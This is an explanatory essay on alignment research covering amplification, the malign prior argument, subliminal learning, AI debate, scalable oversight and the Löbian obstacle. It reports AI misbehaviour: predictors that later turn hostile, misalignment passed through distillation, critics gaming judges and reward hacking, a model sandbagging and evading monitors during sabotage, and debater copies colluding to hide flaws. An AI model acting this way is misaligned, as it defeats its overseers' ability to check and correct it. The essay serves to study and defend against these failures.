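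Christiano prefers remedies that involve looking for the failure before it happens. In informed oversight, a more capable overseer understands how the model produced an answer well enough to notice a purpose like the hidden transmitter's. Worst-case training deals with inputs that haven't come up yet. The overseer searches for situations where the model is especially likely to do harm, looks for a proof that there are none, or studies the model's internals until it is clear why it won't do harm. Both remedies need an overseer more capable than the model, and Christiano hopes amplification itself will provide one. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason to be very pessimistic about either.

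### Predictors with purposes of their own

These arguments assume that training could produce a predictor with an aim of its own. The most detailed case for this concerns Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Christiano devised the argument, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets it out step by step.

Suppose the method has to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole Earth, and a third could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then find the person in it. The third takes far longer to run, but Solomonoff's method weights programs only by their length, and the start of the universe may take less space to describe than the present state of one room. A fourth program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a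 reason to simulate ours, and then report what the person types in their simulation. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, this program might be shorter than the others.

Xu compares this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers have to type every character of a command ten times. Python's exec command runs any text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the imaginary version would be to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program. Nearly all short programs in the imaginary version would therefore lose any safety advantage it had over ordinary Python.

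The inhabitants of the other universe might want to influence decisions in ours. They could work out that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses Solomonoff's method. They would then benefit from predicting correctly for a long time and changing one prediction at a moment that matters to them. No data seen before that moment would count against them. If their program were ten bits shorter than the best honest one, it would have 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight until they acted.

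Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later turns hostile need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the change of behaviour doesn't have to be written into it. The program describes only simple laws and a starting state, and the inhabitants evolve and choose the strategy themselves. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to describe such a universe, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. But he guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to describe a situation in which someone is making an important decision by Solomonoff's method. These figures are very rough, and he claims no expertise in how small a starting pattern could produce intelligent life.

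Another objection is that Solomonoff's method needs unlimited computation. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the inhabitants of a computable universe can't run it or exactly simulate anyone who does. For the argument to work, they must understand the method well enough to exploit it with much less computing power than it takes to run. One reply to that post was that such gaps are extremely common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That makes the gap plausible but doesn't show that anyone could predict the right decision in the right universe.

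Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes how other researchers partly persuaded him of an argument he had doubted. He had thought that if the method gives weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, perhaps people should too. He now thinks the method is mistaken because it treats the predictor as something outside the world, and so has no built-in expectation that its data will reach a computer or a brain. A hypothesis without simulators therefore needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a robot's sensors and not from the middle of a star. Simulators would bother only with places where somebody makes decisions, so a hypothesis that includes them already contains much of that information.

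Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of spare computing power and contain beings who care about universes they can never visit. He guesses that the method probably isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure the question matters for alignment at all.

### From Solomonoff's programs to neural networks

No one can run Solomonoff's method, and neural networks don't search through every possible program. A commenter on Wyeth's post therefore proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time. The resulting predictor's total error over all its data is mathematically guaranteed to exceed that of any efficient predictor by no more than the number of bits needed to describe the efficient one.

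Another commenter objected that this doesn't exclude a program that has goals and waits until a false prediction would serve them. The objection seems right, because the guarantee limits the total error but not when it occurs. Giving the truth a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of error. If the limit is 1,000 bits, the program could make fifty such errors and choose when to make them. Logical induction's good long-run performance didn't rule out a single disastrous answer either.

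The same worry applies to neural networks, even when no simulated universes are involved. Gradient descent may find a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which researchers call learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation. In the transit example, one network might reproduce H's verdicts because it weighs commuting times and flood risk as H does. Another might have the goal of remaining in use, and its search might find that agreeing with H is the best way to achieve that for now. Both would fit every training example, and H's good character would not help to tell them apart.

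Which hypothesis training finds depends on its prior, meaning its built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. He considers whether this might be harmless, since safe and unsafe AI systems would both use networks and neither would gain an advantage, but concludes that it is still a problem for alignment.

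If amplification needs any result from agent foundations, the best candidate is a theory of induction that such hypotheses cannot exploit, and it is the one for which Dewey made an exception. The flaw that Wyeth describes comes from placing the predictor outside its world, which MIRI tries to correct in its work on induction. More examples of H's good judgement would not repair this flaw. The argument about Solomonoff's method gives a reason to expect trouble with neural networks, but it doesn't prove anything about them, since their size and running time are limited. Only work on networks can show how much trouble to expect.

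Christiano told Wei Dai in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that MIRI's programme faces this problem too, because Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have similar flaws. MIRI would have to find a way to look inside opaque hypotheses, or learn which features lead to catastrophic errors and exclude hypotheses that have them. He expects either method to be useful for neural networks as well. MIRI could in turn use techniques from machine learning, such as training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, or letting it act only when several models agree.

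Wei Dai, by contrast, thought the flaws in Solomonoff induction showed that it was the wrong ideal, and that researchers should look for a better one instead of adding safeguards. He compared this to decision theory, where he would rather replace the standard causal theory than patch each case in which it fails. A better ideal of induction, if there is one, might explain why certain safeguards work, but builders could still use those safeguards before anyone found it.

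Christiano told Yudkowsky that agent foundations would help a little with these problems. He thought it could help much more only if people gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. Since the same remedies may serve both programmes, the problem doesn't support the strict claim. The claim would need an argument that every remedy requires the theory, and nobody in these exchanges offers one.

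### What training passes on unseen

Learned optimisation with a hidden aim is hard to study because nobody knows in advance which networks have it. It is easier to give one model a known trait and test whether a second model acquires it from harmless-looking data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happens and called it subliminal learning; *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the design and repeat the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

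Researchers tell a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names the teacher's favourite more often than it did before training. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

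Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the common origin of teacher and student, and a simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose both start with the same internal numbers, and the teacher's then change by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output changes by roughly Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each internal number. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own numbers change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

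δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves partly towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. The calculation holds only for small changes and a shared starting point.

Nature Asia reports that the researchers considered favourite animals and trees very simple traits and left the mechanism for further study. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small addition to it, and so takes less computation than training the whole network. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on giving the student the same introductory text in training and testing. Without that text, the share of answers about wolves fell from 50.4% to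 about 13%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find subliminal learning after training a whole network, so LoRA can't be the entire explanation. The study used small models, mostly with 160 million adjustable numbers, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students chose the animal more often than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting numbers and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one percentage point. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared origin, but it is far weaker without one.

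Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a more serious trait than a fondness for wolves. They trained a teacher to give harmful responses on a narrow subject, such as medicine or finance, and then used it to train a student on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even in unrelated conversations. The effect was stronger when the student wrote all its own answers and the teacher only supplied the probability of each word than when the student copied the teacher's text. With the first method, reading the answers for signs of harm would have been useless as a safeguard, because the teacher wrote none of them.

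All of those students started from the same model as their teacher. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used students that started from different models than their teachers, and training material closer to what an amplified group would produce. They made two teachers from one model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both teachers answered the same science questions, and the students were trained only on correct answers. The researchers tested the students on workplace decisions in which the profitable choice could hurt someone. One student avoided the harmful choice 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. Results varied a lot between models, though. With a different pair of teachers, one student showed hardly any difference, and the students' willingness to help with openly harmful requests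 followed no consistent pattern.

This is close to the X-and-only-X problem. The researchers asked for correct science answers and checked that they had them, but the student's attitudes to harm changed as well. However, the harmful tendency came from a teacher that they had deliberately trained to have it, so the experiments don't show that distillation creates bad aims where there were none, as learned optimisation would. They also cover only one round of copying, so they can't show whether a trait would fade or grow over ten rounds.

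For amplification, the shared origin matters most. Starting A[n+1] from the same network as A[n] is convenient, but it also makes this kind of transfer most likely. In the basic scheme H writes the final answers, which should weaken the transfer, but in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues a model standing in for H produced most of the training data. If A[n] has a bad tendency that H hasn't noticed, H can't rely on keeping it out of A[n+1] by reading the training examples and discarding the suspicious ones. If A[n] is trustworthy, the same process may help. Askin and colleagues found that training with an aligned teacher restored alignment in misaligned students.

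To find what carries a trait, Tang and Yen looked for places in an answer where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up only about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between the students from 28 to 20 percentage points for one model and from 23 to 10 for another. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. Finding these words requires two teachers with known and opposite tendencies, and H would have no such pair for a fault that nobody suspects.

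Testing the student's behaviour may not be enough either. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a network's behaviour in a certain direction when added to its internal activity. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students learned the teacher's vector every time, even when their answers showed no sign of the trait. Researchers have made some progress in finding such traits from the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues, who recovered a teacher's hidden trait by searching for a prompt that accounts for its training examples.

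None of these researchers needed a theory of agency to discover the effect, and what they know about its mechanism comes from experiments and the mathematics of gradient descent. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. In amplification, the teacher includes many copies of A[n], so H has to find out what A[n] is like before training its successor.

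## Checking the work of a model that knows more than its overseer

Christiano's remedy for answers that serve a hidden purpose is informed oversight, which depends on understanding how a model reached a particular answer. In the exchange that MIRI published, he suggests that one way to gain this understanding is to train a second model that shares the first model's internal numbers and explains what the first is doing.

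The overseer also has to be more capable than the model, and a group made up of H and several copies of A[n] should be, at least while A[n+1] is in training. But the model may learn things from its training data that nobody in the group could put into words, as with Christiano's stock market program. The group may then be more capable in general but know less about the question at hand, so it needs a way to check answers it could not have produced.

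### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second model do most of the checking. Two models, usually copies of the same one, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. A model wins only if the other loses, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues developed debate while trying to better understand amplification.

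Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first model, says Alaska, and Bob, the second, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full list of reasons for and against each place. In debate the opponent looks for the weak point, whereas in amplification H has to think of the right sub-questions, which Ought's participants found hard.

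Checking one disputed step can be far easier than producing an answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Say Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all. But Alice also has to give a figure for each half of the range, and she says 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above it. The judge can check that these add up. Her opponent, Bob, has also done the count, so he knows the second figure is wrong and points to it. Alice must then split that half in two, and so on. After at most twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, which Alice has to call prime although it isn't. The judge has done about twenty additions and tested one number. If Alice had given the correct total, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

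Whether this works for ordinary questions depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider the truth of that claim an empirical question.

### What the theorem proves

For their mathematical result, they replace the human judge with a program J that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps J takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single model offers an answer and J checks it, the method can solve the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. An opponent who tries to refute the answer extends its reach, and further turns extend it again. Alice wins a long debate if

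∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₀ and then answer each of Bob's replies so that J decides for her, whatever Bob says. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE there is a judge J for which the best play by both sides gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

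Working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves is one such problem. An amateur who could never find the winning move can still check the rules and count the score after two masters have played. Amplification can in theory solve the same class of problems, because PSPACE can also be defined by questions that split into sub-questions to a polynomial depth.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge that was a small neural network. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the programs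 chose the pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance.

Human judges make mistakes, and a debater trained to win will look for them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption of a perfect judge in a simpler setting, where one model defends its answer to a person. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, so somebody has to estimate both rates for each use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different worry, that a debater can win with true statements and still frame them in a way that slants the judge's later decisions. In amplification, those decisions train later models.

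### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice's count because he knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that an honest debater often doesn't know which part of an argument is wrong. They had run debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. One trick was to say something vague and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Their rules for AI debaters therefore require saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and show the judge any inconsistency.

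They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the fatal error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors by citing a test that identifies such numbers and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always say which one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof has an error somewhere.

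A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the dishonest one. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

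The honest debater can't always avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument, because experts often rely on concepts and experience that they can't reduce to a few steps for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each was less than half complete after about thirty steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

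This greatly weakens the theory's guarantee. If the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a complete proof that a fast judge could check using random numbers. Barnes and Christiano think the same problem may seriously limit amplification, in which H also relies on many sub-answers that nobody has checked together.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

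Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that the debater with the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in such steps may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

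*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim further. Human judgement settles the last and smallest one. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is large.

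Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules Bob had to name it and would probably fail. Now he can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by at most one point.

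Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the sub-claims and her argument is stable. They also prove that, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can win on average, even if her argument is unstable. The method may therefore reject true answers, but it should not reward false ones.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To remove the majority, a critic has to overturn a quarter of these positive studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right is less stable, with a ρ of 10, because one wrong step breaks it. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true answer are too unstable, she loses, because Bob and the judge can't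 tell them from obfuscated ones.

The method also has practical drawbacks. In the proof, the computing power allowed to Bob includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her claims into very few parts at a time. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, this is 1/4,096 on a scale where the largest payoff is 1. Noise in human judgements could easily hide an advantage that small.

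The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it allows a rare but disastrous error. The theorem doesn't show how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano suspected that many important decisions have no arguments small or robust enough to check. The main theorem was wrong when it first appeared, because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

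### How well overseers do in tests

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had models play four games in the roles of overseer and adversary, and gave each model a score for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's score is O and the adversary's is M, the overseer wins with probability

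p = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When two models are 400 points apart, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

For that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time in a war game where an AI tries to escape from its developer, 10.0% when the adversary hides a malfunction in code, and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. The figure for debate is 51.7%, but a judge would get 50% by tossing a coin. All the rates fall as the overseen model gets stronger.

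These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against an adversary of equal general ability. Against an adversary 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and the chance of success is 50%. With one model in between, each check has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, all three checks succeed only about 56% of the time, because there are more checks that can fail.

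Engels and colleagues estimated how such chains would perform from the results of single games, without running a chain. They note that a failure at one step could make later failures more or less likely. The adversaries were ordinary models told to deceive, and the overseers were all models rather than humans. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about amplification, but they don't support the idea that oversight gets easier by itself as models improve.

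Debate has done better as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. When a second player criticised each solution, the judge's reliability stayed about the same for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed up, which matters more than the small difference at the peak, because people without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

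The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which can also cut off useful explanations. They think a debater trained without such limits will probably learn to manipulate the judge by default. They also cite a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic won with spurious objections.

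*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges, who read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific developments. The researchers chose the topics and participants so that about half began with a false belief. After the debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges voted, with more confident votes counting for more, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

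People guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest success. The comparison with a single adviser is also a little unfair, because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having judges evaluate the stronger model's own answer, with or without a critic.

### Less to read in the model's own reasoning

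Debate needs only the statements that the models make to the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' training, neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning. Informed oversight also requires the overseer to see how the model arrived at its answer. The easiest way to see this has been to read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

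OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that a new architecture also keeps part of Astra's reasoning out of natural language, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the first press report about this had caused undue alarm.

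OpenAI notes that these failures mostly occurred when testers asked for them, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. But an overseer most needs insight into a model's reasoning when the model withholds it. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models without depending on the models' written reasoning. Christiano's explanation-generating model would be one such way, if researchers can make it work.

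### Whose theory does the work

Theory has helped here. The PSPACE result shows why debate might help judges decide questions they couldn't decide alone, and the later proofs address a problem that Barnes and Christiano had found in trials with people. But the mathematics comes from computational complexity, game theory and online learning, and none of the proofs relies on an account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. This counts against the strict claim, because oversight has so far needed a different kind of theory from the one agent foundations was set up to find.

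Their subjects do overlap in one place, logical uncertainty, because Bob has to give odds on claims whose truth is already fixed but would take too long to work out. His probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, with her limited computing power, can't gain much from their errors. Garrabrant and colleagues judge their market prices by a similar standard. Prover-estimator debate needs a weaker result, though, since Bob only has to withstand one opponent in one kind of game, and the proof specifies how much computing power that takes.

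### Would two copies compete?

All of these theorems assume that each debater wants to win. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides, so that neither is too strong for the other. Engels and colleagues mention that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but do not study this.

If the copies care only about winning, they have nothing to gain by working together. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so they average half a win each whatever they do. This can change if they also care about something outside the debate. Suppose one copy, Alice, proposes a flood plan with a hidden weakness, and both she and the other copy, Bob, would like the city to adopt it. Winning is worth 1 to a copy, losing is worth 0, and adoption of the plan is worth 0.2 to each of them. Bob gets 1 if he exposes the weakness and only 0.2 if he keeps quiet, so it seems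 that he should speak up.

But Bob might reason that every copy in his position will decide as he does, and that he could just as easily have been Alice. The copies average 0.5 if they all expose such weaknesses and 0.7 if they all keep quiet. If Bob reasons this way, he keeps quiet, and the judge approves the plan. His choice has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, which Soares and Fallenstein use to argue that standard causal reasoning is inadequate. In a debate, the causal reasoning they criticise keeps the overseer safe. A model with a decision theory closer to the one they were looking for might be harder to oversee through debate.

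Training pushes in the other direction. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each player for its own result, so a critic would have received less reward for keeping quiet about errors than for pointing them out. Their copies competed so hard that the researchers had to restrain one of them. However, a mathematics problem gives neither player much reason to want a wrong answer accepted. Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop their two copies of Claude from converging on the same position, but they attributed the convergence to the model's training in truthfulness. Neither study tested copies that shared an aim.

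Builders could use two differently trained models, whose decisions would be less closely linked, but they would then have to make sure the two were equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because the judge has no independent test of honesty and the two could agree on a consistent lie. A theory of decisions by correlated agents could show when debaters would gain by staying silent about each other's false claims and which rewards would prevent this, but not whether a particular network reasons that way, since training need not produce an agent that follows any such theory. Researchers would have to test that by giving copies of the network a shared stake in a false answer and seeing whether they still expose each other.

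## Passing trust from each model to a stronger successor

H relies on copies of A[n+1] to help train and check A[n+2], so one bad approval can spoil every later round. H also has to approve A[n+1] without being able to predict all its answers.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not know what moves it would play against him. The online article *Vingean reflection* explains that they did know how it searched through possible lines of play, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be effective at it. MIRI wanted a general theory of this kind of trust. In *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. MIRI began with an agent that trusts only what it can prove.

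### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic and for reasoning about proofs. The AI could build a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Approving it should be easy, since it is exactly as cautious as its maker. The AI would argue like this:

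1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The AI doesn't know which actions its successor will think of, so it needs the second step for all of them. To rely on the successor's proofs in general, it needs T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. Anyone who uses T presumably believes this already. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this implication only when it can also prove φ itself.

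Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Löb's argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T can prove that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. The rest goes as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves the equivalent statement, □ψ → φ.
2. T can verify its own proofs, so if T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. Combined with step 1, this means that T proves φ.
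3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
5. The last statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T can verify that too, so it proves □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

The argument works for any φ. If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, it would prove everything, including that 1 = 2, and the AI would approve any successor. If T is consistent, it can't prove the general principle, so the AI can't use that principle to approve even an exact copy of itself.

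This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Christiano attended the November 2012 MIRI workshop where they refined the work, so he was familiar with it when he later doubted its importance.

The AI could still approve a successor by working out each action the successor will take and proving each one safe. That is possible for a simple successor, but not for one that is valuable because it will think of things its maker can't.

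### Repairs that keep the proofs

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten successors, the latest AI uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

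Each AI in the chain has weaker logic than its maker, which is awkward because it is supposed to be more capable. But someone who planned thirty rounds could start with T₃₀. The limit is therefore a more serious problem for an AI that rewrites itself indefinitely than for a loop with a known number of rounds.

Fallenstein found a way for some idealised agents to avoid the countdown. All generations use one theory containing a number κ, and each agent trusts its successor's proofs as if they used κ − 1 in place of κ. No generation is the last, because κ has no definite value.

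An agent can also be too trusting. Suppose an AI has to get a button pressed, but it doesn't matter when. If it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. If every successor does the same, the button never gets pressed. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A repair therefore has to let each agent trust the next without letting all of them put off the job forever.

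In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited principle of this kind into an existing proof-checking program. Its users could infer "this statement is true" from "this statement is provable", but had to accept axioms stronger than the program's own. Dewey reports that some of the outside reviewers he consulted found their paper novel and impressive.

### Trust in degrees

H's assistants will usually have probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong, who has also criticised amplification, observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can think its successor's conclusions are very likely true without accepting the principle that causes the collapse.

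Logical inductors, the idealised reasoners whose beliefs are market prices, have a property of this kind. Leaving out some technical conditions, if Pₙ is the inductor's probability on day n and Pₘ its probability on some later day, then for large n

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least about p. Suppose φ is a claim about a digit of π that the inductor hasn't had time to calculate. If it learned that it would give φ a probability above 80% next month, it would give φ at least about 80% today. It treats its later probability as better informed, though not certain to be right.

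This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but H needs more. The later reasoner in the theorem is the same inductor after more thought, whereas A[n+1] is a newly trained network. The theorem also covers only beliefs, not aims, so a successor could predict the effects of a flood perfectly and use the prediction to do harm. Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, this one applies only in the long run.

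*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers decisions as well as beliefs. It defines trust this way: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition covers an AI's trust in its later self, a person's trust in an AI, and an AI's trust in a person. The paper connects the last of these with corrigibility, because an AI that trusts its overseer does not want to interfere when the overseer modifies it.

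An agent may fail to trust its later self even if its goals never change. Suppose a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands on heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands on tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

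After the coin lands on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that follows standard decision theory will refuse. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this conflict because it does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

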